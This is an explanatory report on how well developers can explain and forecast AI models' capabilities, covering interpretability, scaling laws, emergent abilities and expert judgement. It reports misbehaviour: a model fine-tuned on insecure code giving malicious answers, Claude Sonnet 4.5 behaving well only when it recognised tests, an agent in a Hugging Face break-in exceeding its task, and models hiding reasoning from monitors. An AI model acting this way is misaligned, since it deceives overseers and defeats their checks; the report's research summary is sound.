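The best-studied attempt to explain a surprising behaviour began in February 2025, after Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The new model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

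From the start, the researchers could partly explain the model's broad malice by its training, because they had chosen the data and could compare the result with other models. When they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class, the malice did not appear. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it, and the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter. But the researchers did not know what had changed inside the model.

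Four months later, in June 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* offered an explanation. In this account, a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning it on sabotage strengthens features for the unpleasant characters, and these affect its answers on every subject. The researchers made a normal model misaligned by strengthening such features, and improved a misaligned model by weakening them.

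Researchers were still working out the details a year later. A feature found in a model that is already misaligned may be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of randomly chosen directions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the model loses its ability to keep different characters apart. The paper proposes an experiment to test whether the assistant can shift towards harmful characters without losing that ability.

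*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tries to connect the features with the data. It compares a model fine-tuned on harmful instructions with another fine-tuned on harmless material from the same field, so that changes caused by the subject matter cancel out. It then takes the 200 features whose activity rose most in each field as possible causes, and researchers narrow the list by hand.

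Four months is fairly quick, but this was an easy case. The researchers had created the problem deliberately, knew which data had caused it, and could easily recreate it. A company that finds strange behaviour in a finished model has to search for the data that caused it. Four months would also be too long to wait for most release decisions, since leading developers now often release new models within weeks of each other.

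### Less ambition, more urgency

Interpretability researchers have become less hopeful about explaining whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards methods that help with immediate safety problems. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", although it could not rule out success with more time and investment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he had once hoped for a full account of how models work, but had come to see interpretability research as one useful tool among several.

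The team was particularly critical of its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 making them reproduce a model's activity more closely, without knowing how close a match was needed. It had also predicted that detectors built from interpretable features would work better in unfamiliar conditions, but this was mostly false.

Still, the team released a large set of these tools in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of the company's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The tools total more than a trillion parameters, many times more than the models they examine. However, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, as having the type of tool that Anthropic used to trace addition. Outside researchers can therefore study models of moderate size in some detail,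 but these tools don't extend to the largest commercial models.

The team's favourite example of pragmatic work comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition, and that the rate rose to about 8% when they subtracted it. They were able to discover that the test results were misleading without working out a full circuit. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

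Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but now prioritises research likely to improve safety within 18 months. This includes looking for the root causes of misbehaviour and detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't express in words. The tools for this are improving. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a better method in *Circuits Updates* for reading which concepts are active in a model's middle layers, though they asked readers to treat it as preliminary.

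Some researchers still pursue a complete explanation. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in a 26,000-word blog post that neural networks are much easier to read than most researchers think. Cammarata re-examined the neuron that responds to cars and cats, and concluded that it detects a V shape common to both. This is a single neuron in an old image model, so it is weak evidence about today's language models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's argument little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Altman has taken a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner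 workings of the best models. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, so Hilton's figure is best read as an informed opinion that researchers understand very little.

Meanwhile, developers are losing some of their easiest evidence. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Haiku's account of its addition shows that a model can describe its own method incorrectly, but written reasoning is often still informative. According to VandeHei and Allen, investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found that one agent had written in its notes that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task.

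OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing anything down. The Information reported that a new technique might be responsible for the change in Astra. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the change was unintentional. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored.

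The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what they write when they do reason in writing. Models that are better at predicting text tend to need less written reasoning, and training with rewards or on text from other models can give them more control over what they write in it. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, wrote in September 2026 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". He thought auditors would need new techniques, including ones based on interpretability, to keep up.

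### Explanations that pass too easily

If developers had to explain a capability before release, someone would have to judge whether the explanation was good enough, and current tests of explanations are easier to pass than they appear.

One popular test, causal scrubbing, checks whether an explanation is sufficient. Suppose a developer says that one circuit does a model's addition and the rest of the model is irrelevant to it. A tester replaces the activity in the rest of the model with activity from unrelated prompts. If the model can still add, the circuit is sufficient for addition.

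But a developer could instead say that the whole model is responsible for addition. The tester would then have no irrelevant parts to replace, so the model would add as well as before, and the explanation would pass without explaining anything. A better test would also limit the size of the explanation and disable the parts it names one at a time to check that each is necessary.

Tests of whether a part is necessary can mislead, because models often reach an answer by several paths at once. In the Dallas example, Haiku also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. If a tester disables one path and another makes up for it, a part that normally matters will look unnecessary. An unimportant part can also look necessary, since a large enough change almost anywhere in a model will disrupt its answers, so researchers compare the effects of their changes with those of random changes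 of the same size.

Weaker evidence can also look like an explanation. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to detect information in a model's activity. Kendiukhov explains that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, and that a powerful probe may be computing it itself. For example, a probe might detect whether a sum is odd or even, although the model never uses that fact to add.

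A true explanation can also mislead people about what it leaves out. If researchers trace ten circuits in a model and find nothing dangerous, a circuit they didn't trace may still be dangerous. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and they think finding no problems should only slightly reduce the belief that a model is dangerous.

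The most convincing explanations let people predict something new. The researchers who changed 1995 to 1998 could predict from their explanation which wrong answer the model would give, which they could not have done from the claim that the whole model matters. A regulator could ask developers to make such predictions about prompts they have not seen.

### What would pass today

The table applies these standards to some of the behaviours described so far. "In outline" means that developers know roughly what kind of training produced the behaviour but have not traced it to particular examples.

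| Behaviour | Explanation by training | Explanation by mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (capability) | In outline | Largely, in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Naming a state's capital, given one of its cities (capability) | In outline | Largely for the tested prompts, in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Replying in Russian for no reason (propensity) | Yes, in Claude Opus 4.6 | Partly |
| Malice after training on insecure code (propensity) | Largely, in experiments | Partly, and still under study |
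| Finding unknown security flaws (capability) | In outline | No |

Even the successful explanations of mechanism come from a small model released in 2024. A newer model may add numbers differently, so its developer would have to repeat the work. The published circuits also mostly explain single words and short answers, while finding a security flaw may involve reading thousands of lines of code, running tools and trying many ideas.

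A requirement to explain capabilities by their training would be easier to meet, but which capabilities passed would depend on how much detail it demanded. OpenAI can presumably say that Astra's hacking skill comes from training on a lot of code and programming practice. If that were enough, almost every capability would pass. If the company had to identify the data responsible and prove its effect by retraining the model without it, most skills from the main training run would fail. If it had to explain the mechanism, neither Astra's hacking ability nor its ability to write a decent essay would pass.

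## Can a model's capabilities be forecast before it is trained?

Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a new model will predict text. They can roughly forecast its overall ability, but can forecast its score on a single benchmark only some of the time. The evidence that forecasts work is weakest for dangerous skills such as hacking, where they would be most useful.

### What a scaling law predicts

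Developers call a model's error on text its loss. To measure it, they give the model a passage from outside its training data and look up the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model has read "I really like" and gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5. At 25%, the loss would be 1.39. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens.

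A scaling law relates this loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the most widely used version in 2022:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can always guess the next word. *A* and *B* determine how much the model's limited size and limited data add to the loss, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly those additions shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Researchers train a series of small models, find the five constants that best fit their losses, and then calculate the loss for the *N* and *D* of the model they plan to build. Hoffmann's team estimated α at about 0.34, so doubling the number of parameters reduces the middle term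 by about a fifth and doesn't change the other two.

Forecasting from smaller models can work very well. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had forecast the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any results from the run.

The quality of such a forecast depends on how carefully the developer prepares it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The small models were very sensitive to training settings, such as how far each step moves the parameters. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a reliable law. With 64 they could see one, but it was imprecise, and it became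 accurate only with 256. Even then, small errors grew as the researchers extrapolated to larger models.

A model's loss can also fall exactly as forecast without anyone knowing what the model has learned. Suppose one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a four-digit sum. If the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%, it has learned to add, but its average loss falls by only about 0.00005. Slightly better predictions of commas could lower the loss by the same amount.

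There is good evidence that models trained on the same data have much the same capabilities when they reach the same loss, whatever their size or design. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this. But it only helps a developer that already has a model with that loss to examine, so it can't be used to forecast the capabilities of the first model to reach a lower loss than any before it. Those are the capabilities people most want to know in advance.

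### Sudden skills and harsh marking

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic drew attention to this problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One of their examples was GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Loss falls smoothly over the same range of sizes, so the developer could not have predicted this jump from the loss.

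Later that year, Jason Wei and colleagues called such skills "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They listed dozens of examples, including arithmetic and unscrambling words.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

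| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 has learned a lot, but its mark rises only to 11%. The smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the mark to 60%. The weakest model in the table would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions, so a researcher might conclude that it had no ability.

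When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under just two marking rules, one requiring an exact match and the other a correct multiple-choice answer. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image models by marking them harshly. This is strong evidence that marking can produce such jumps, because they made jumps disappear and appear by changing only the marking.

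Still, Kendiukhov describes studies that found sharp improvements even when they used continuous scores. In these studies, a model of any size may perform at chance on a difficult task until its loss has fallen far enough.

All-or-nothing scoring often measures what matters in practice. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits right goes to the wrong account, and an attack program that is 95% right may not run. A score that gives partial credit is useful for forecasting, but developers then have to convert the forecast into the chance of complete success, which magnifies any error. If a developer forecasts an accuracy of 0.90 on each token, give or take 0.03, the chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right could be anywhere from 25% to 48%.

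A forecast also requires someone to think of the test beforehand. Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored tasks people already knew about, but a developer can't plot a smooth curve for a skill it has never tried to measure. Burda and Edwards found that their models had learned addition after leaving them running for days, and they could easily have missed this if they had not been testing for it.

### Forecasting a single benchmark

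If harsh marking were the whole problem, researchers could find a better score for each benchmark and extrapolate from that. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often a simple trend holds in practice. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and plotted models' scores against their losses. They looked for a close fit to a curve of the form

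*y* = *a*·exp(*cx*) + *b*

where *y* is the score, *x* is the loss, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to each task. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. On some of the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. On others they jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

The trends also depended on choices that look unimportant. Researchers compared two collections of training text, C4 and RedPajama, using a reading comprehension test. Which collection seemed better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code. A test of common sense gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another. The two studies used much of the same data but differed in details such as how many answers the model could choose from.

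The 39% success rate may not generalize, because it comes from one study's tasks and fairly small models. A jump that doesn't fit this curve might also fit another. In at least one case, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models' losses were too close together. Lourie, Hu and Cho say better techniques may solve some of these problems. Gadre and colleagues had done better by predicting the average error across many tasks, where the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel out.

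OpenAI had mixed results forecasting GPT-4's scores on particular tests. Its prediction of GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, was mostly accurate. Another test measured whether a model can judge a past decision without being swayed by how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it, so extrapolation would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

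A model's performance is easier to forecast once the model exists. Lexin Zhou and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), rated more than 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge each one needs. They ran 15 models on the questions and estimated how demanding a question each model could handle on each scale. They could then use these profiles to predict fairly well whether a model would answer a new question correctly, even one from an unfamiliar benchmark. A developer could use this method to decide which tasks to trust a finished model with, but using it before training would require forecasting the model's profile.

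A developer can reasonably forecast a new model's benchmark score if its own smaller models follow a clear trend on that benchmark and it will train the new model in much the same way. The developer can't assume that such a trend exists, and a good forecast on one benchmark is little evidence that it can forecast another.

### The break in 2026

Most of this research used small, public models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its own models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a set of its own computer code before any later training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that companies should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026),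 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released. By Raschka's formula, the typical probability that the model gave to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, excluding the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. The multiple is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

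The way OpenAI measured loss probably doesn't explain the whole break, though it could explain part of its size. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the set of test code was small, and that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. Anthropic's figures, measured on different data, also show loss falling faster, but the change is less dramatic. According to 机器之心, the loss of Anthropic's models fell by 0.034 in the two years to February 2025, and by 0.025 in the seven months from April to November 2026. The recent fall would look somewhat slower among released models alone, because the last of these models is unreleased.

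In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) writes that the most likely explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up the first stage of training. On this account, the company fixed the problem and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being nearly three years apart, which gives this some support. If gw is right, loss should soon start falling more slowly, but if AI is now speeding up research, the fast trend could continue or accelerate. There is less than a year of data after the break, so it is hard to tell which explanation is correct.

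The break does not show that scaling laws have failed. A scaling law relates loss to model size and data, not to time, for one way of training. A company that finds better data or a better network design therefore has to fit the constants again. OpenAI may have done this and forecast all its 2026 losses correctly. Raschka would have liked to see the losses plotted against computing power, which would help outsiders tell whether OpenAI used more computing power or used it more efficiently.

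The break is a much bigger problem for forecasts based on dates. A line fitted to the earlier years would have predicted that loss would fall by 0.017 in the nine months from February 2026. On METR's second line it fell by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. A margin of error would not have helped much, because forecasters usually base it on how far past results lie from the line, and all those results came from before the break.

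The same problem affects forecasts about capabilities. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that people should expect "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, loss would reach that range between mid-2028 and spring 2029 on the old trend, but in February or March 2027 on the new one. A company that planned its safeguards around the old trend could be more than a year late.

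Even a perfect forecast of the date would not specify what the capabilities will be. According to thezvi, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### From loss to overall ability

Loss also does not reflect anything that happens later in training, when developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, programming and other skills. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training rewards successful attempts. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

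Models with almost the same loss can differ considerably in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, and Anthropic keeps its own version of it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models also had almost identical losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

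Forecasters can do better by adding information about these later improvements. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models (models that write out long reasoning before they answer) whose developers had published the parameters. A simple formula using each model's loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on the index. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored about 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Measuring loss on web text, code or other material made little difference to the results. However, Ivanov fitted the formula to existing models, which is easier than predicting new ones, and he is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' private models.

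Researchers can also make forecasts from benchmark scores instead of loss. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this for about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Scores on different benchmarks were so closely correlated that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation. Within each family of models, these factors improved steadily with computing power, although some families used it more efficiently than others. The researchers could then use weaker models' results to predict stronger models' scores on harder tasks, including tasks that others had called emergent. They could also predict fairly well how GPT-4 would perform on tasks that require acting as an agent.

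These trends can also break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no change in pace, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The blogger nostalgebraist found in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index began rising about twice as fast for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's trend was fairly straight before and after its break.

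According to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis, ability rose a great deal between GPT-4o and o3 while loss hardly moved. In 2026 loss fell very fast, but the ability index did not speed up nearly as much. A forecaster who had used the earlier years to estimate how many points of ability a given fall in loss corresponds to would have been badly wrong about 2026.

Developers can still reasonably forecast overall ability. A developer that knows its planned training methods and has tested smaller models can probably give a useful range for its next model's score. The range should be wide enough to allow for a break in the trend. According to Ivanov, Epoch AI puts the recent trend at 16.6 points a year, so a forecast that assumed half that speed would be about 8 points too low after a year.

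### Forecasting dangerous skills

We can infer from a good forecast of overall ability that a model will probably be better at many things, likely including hacking, but not whether it will be able to break into a well-defended network. An attack may take a hundred steps, so the problem with ten-token answers becomes much worse. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes the attack 13% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.5%, 61%. Real agents often notice mistakes and try again, which makes success more likely, but forecasters then have to predict that ability too.

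*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) addresses the narrower problem of predicting how a finished model will behave when far more people use it than ever tested it. A developer might test a model on a thousand requests and see no harmful answers, then release it and receive a million requests. One of those million may be much more likely to produce a harmful answer than any in the test.

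Their method estimates the probability that the model will respond harmfully to each test request, even when that probability is too small for a harmful answer to be seen. It converts the probabilities into scores and keeps the ten highest. In many kinds of data, the most extreme values follow a regular pattern, so the score of the riskiest request rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of requests expected after release. They reported useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry.

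A forecast from ten numbers depends heavily on which requests were in the test, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that users will make similar requests, but an attacker searching for a weakness will not. The method is useful for deciding whether to release a finished model, but it needs that model's probabilities, so nobody can use it before training.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small models on an artificial language and tried to predict during training when each would learn to continue a sequence it had seen earlier. This skill depends on induction heads, which form after a simpler circuit that looks at the previous token. Howe predicted that the skill would appear between 825 and 1,125 training steps after this simpler circuit reached a certain strength.

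In 30 runs that differed only in their random starting points, the alarm came a median of 975 steps before the model learned the skill, or about 15% of training. A rule based on loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the runs would learn the skill, but it gave only 50 steps' warning, when the skill was already appearing.

Howe then wrote the rule down before testing it on new runs. The skill appeared in the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. However, halving the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) or the batch size (how much text the model sees at each step) more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the skill. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that the skill would appear at about 1.19 times the number of steps it took to trigger the alarm. The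 new rule passed another blind test on all 5 runs.

Howe also checked for false alarms, which few studies of early warnings do. The checks used models that were blocked from learning the skill, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule raised no false alarms at first. Howe then designed a language in which the simpler circuit was useful for something else, and the rule raised a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs. Howe fixed this by requiring early signs of the skill in the model's behaviour as well as the circuit. With the appropriate rule for each language, there were no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, although a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9% could also produce that result.

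This test was careful, but it covered a very small case. The models in the main experiments had two layers and ran on a single graphics card, and the only skill tested was one for which researchers already knew the circuit that forms before it. Howe writes that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor, and that leading companies train each large model only once, so they can't calibrate a rule on 30 similar runs. To forecast a skill like hacking this way, researchers would first have to find the circuits that form before it, and nobody has yet explained how that skill works even in a finished model.

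Before training, a developer has little basis for a precise forecast of a particular dangerous skill, and a forecast that the skill will be absent is the least trustworthy. During training, the developer can still save copies of the model, test each one, and write down what it expects the next test to show. These forecasts come later and leave less time to respond than one made before training, but they are based on tests of the model being built.

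## How reliable is an expert's feeling of surprise or understanding?

An expert's feeling of surprise or understanding is only weak evidence about a model. To judge how weak, we would need to know how often experts feel they understand a model that has a problem, and how often they are surprised by a model that has none. Nobody seems to have published either rate for the people who test AI models. The best evidence comes from studies of similar judgements, and most of it is discouraging.

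### How does a zip work?

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people understand everyday things. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. Next they had to explain in writing, step by step, how four of the items worked and how each step caused the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

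People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them than before, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. General boastfulness doesn't fully explain it, because people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. A developer that claimed to have an explanation by mechanism would also be judging whether it knows how something works.

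One possible reason is that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. An engineer who has spent months prompting a model and can usually get it to do what they want could easily make the same mistake.

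Training does not seem to cure the illusion of understanding, since researchers have found it in experts as well as novices. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) argues that scientists are especially likely to think they understand something when they have a mathematical model that predicts it well. In the 1690s, Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was most likely. Newton calculated the right answer, but the reason he gave for it would have produced wrong answers to slightly different questions. Similarly, a developer whose scaling law correctly forecasts a model's loss could wrongly believe they know why the forecast worked.

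In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) doubts that scientists generally think they understand more than they do, because every explanation is incomplete and scientists who treat explanations as provisional can recognize this. Heck recommends preregistration, which means writing down a prediction and how to test it before seeing the results. This would work for developers too, even if Heck is wrong about scientists.

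A developer's lack of any sense of magic is therefore weak evidence that it understands its model. Most people don't find zips magical, but they still can't explain how they work. Using something every day makes it feel less mysterious even if nobody has explained it, so engineers may stop calling a model magic simply because they are used to it. A company could easily repeat Rozenblit and Keil's procedure by asking its engineers to write out how the model does something before accepting their claim to understand it.

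### Why wrong explanations feel right

The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) observes in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that scientists, like everyone else, treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is good, although good explanations can fail to produce the feeling and bad ones can produce it. Ptolemy, for example, was sure that the Earth lay at the centre of the universe. Trout attributes much of the feeling to two well-documented biases, hindsight and overconfidence.

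Hindsight bias makes events seem more predictable once people know they happened. Trout describes an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, who asked people in 1972 to estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened, and lower ones to outcomes they believed had not. Among those asked after three to six months, 84% showed the bias.

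Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, suggest several causes of the bias. People selectively remember information that fits the outcome, and when an outcome is easy to understand they conclude that it must have been likely. They also want to avoid blame. Engineers whose model has just done something alarming might therefore sincerely say that they had half expected it. A developer's statement that it was not surprised is very weak evidence that it foresaw the behavior, unless it wrote down a forecast beforehand.

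Trout cites a study of overconfidence in which people named the most common causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which imply being right about 99% of the time, they were right only 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Other researchers have found overconfidence among physicists, economists and demographers reasoning about their own subjects. Trout's main worry is that people treat a feeling of understanding as a sign that they can stop looking for other explanations, so overconfidence can make them stop too soon.

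A satisfying explanation is sometimes true, as Darwin's experience with natural selection shows. The philosopher Henk de Regt objected that Trout gave understanding no useful role in science, though *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* calls this a fundamental misreading. For a release rule, it is enough to accept Trout's narrower claim that people reliably judge their own accuracy only when they have a good theory of what they are judging. Researchers have no such theory for most of what large models do, so a feeling of understanding deserves less trust here than in most sciences.

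### Experts against the benchmarks

Forecasts are easier to check than feelings because forecasters write them down. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They expected the best AI system to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, by the end of June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. They also expected 57.1% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of recognising images altered to fool the system.

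The forecasters had predicted that AI would reach 52% on MATH in 2025, and Steinhardt wrote at the time that he found this surprisingly high. AI came within two points of that score three years early, so lowering the forecast to match an expert's instinct would have made it worse.

In a larger test that began in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. The two groups did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Both underestimated AI's progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future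 of AI Research*. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Two companies' models reached the gold standard in July 2025.

These results make surprise harder to interpret. If experts keep expecting too little, most new models will surprise them, including harmless ones. Their surprise would then mainly reflect their low expectations, and would do little to distinguish an update that needs investigating from one that is simply better than the last. Experts who have learned to expect rapid progress might not be surprised even when they should be.

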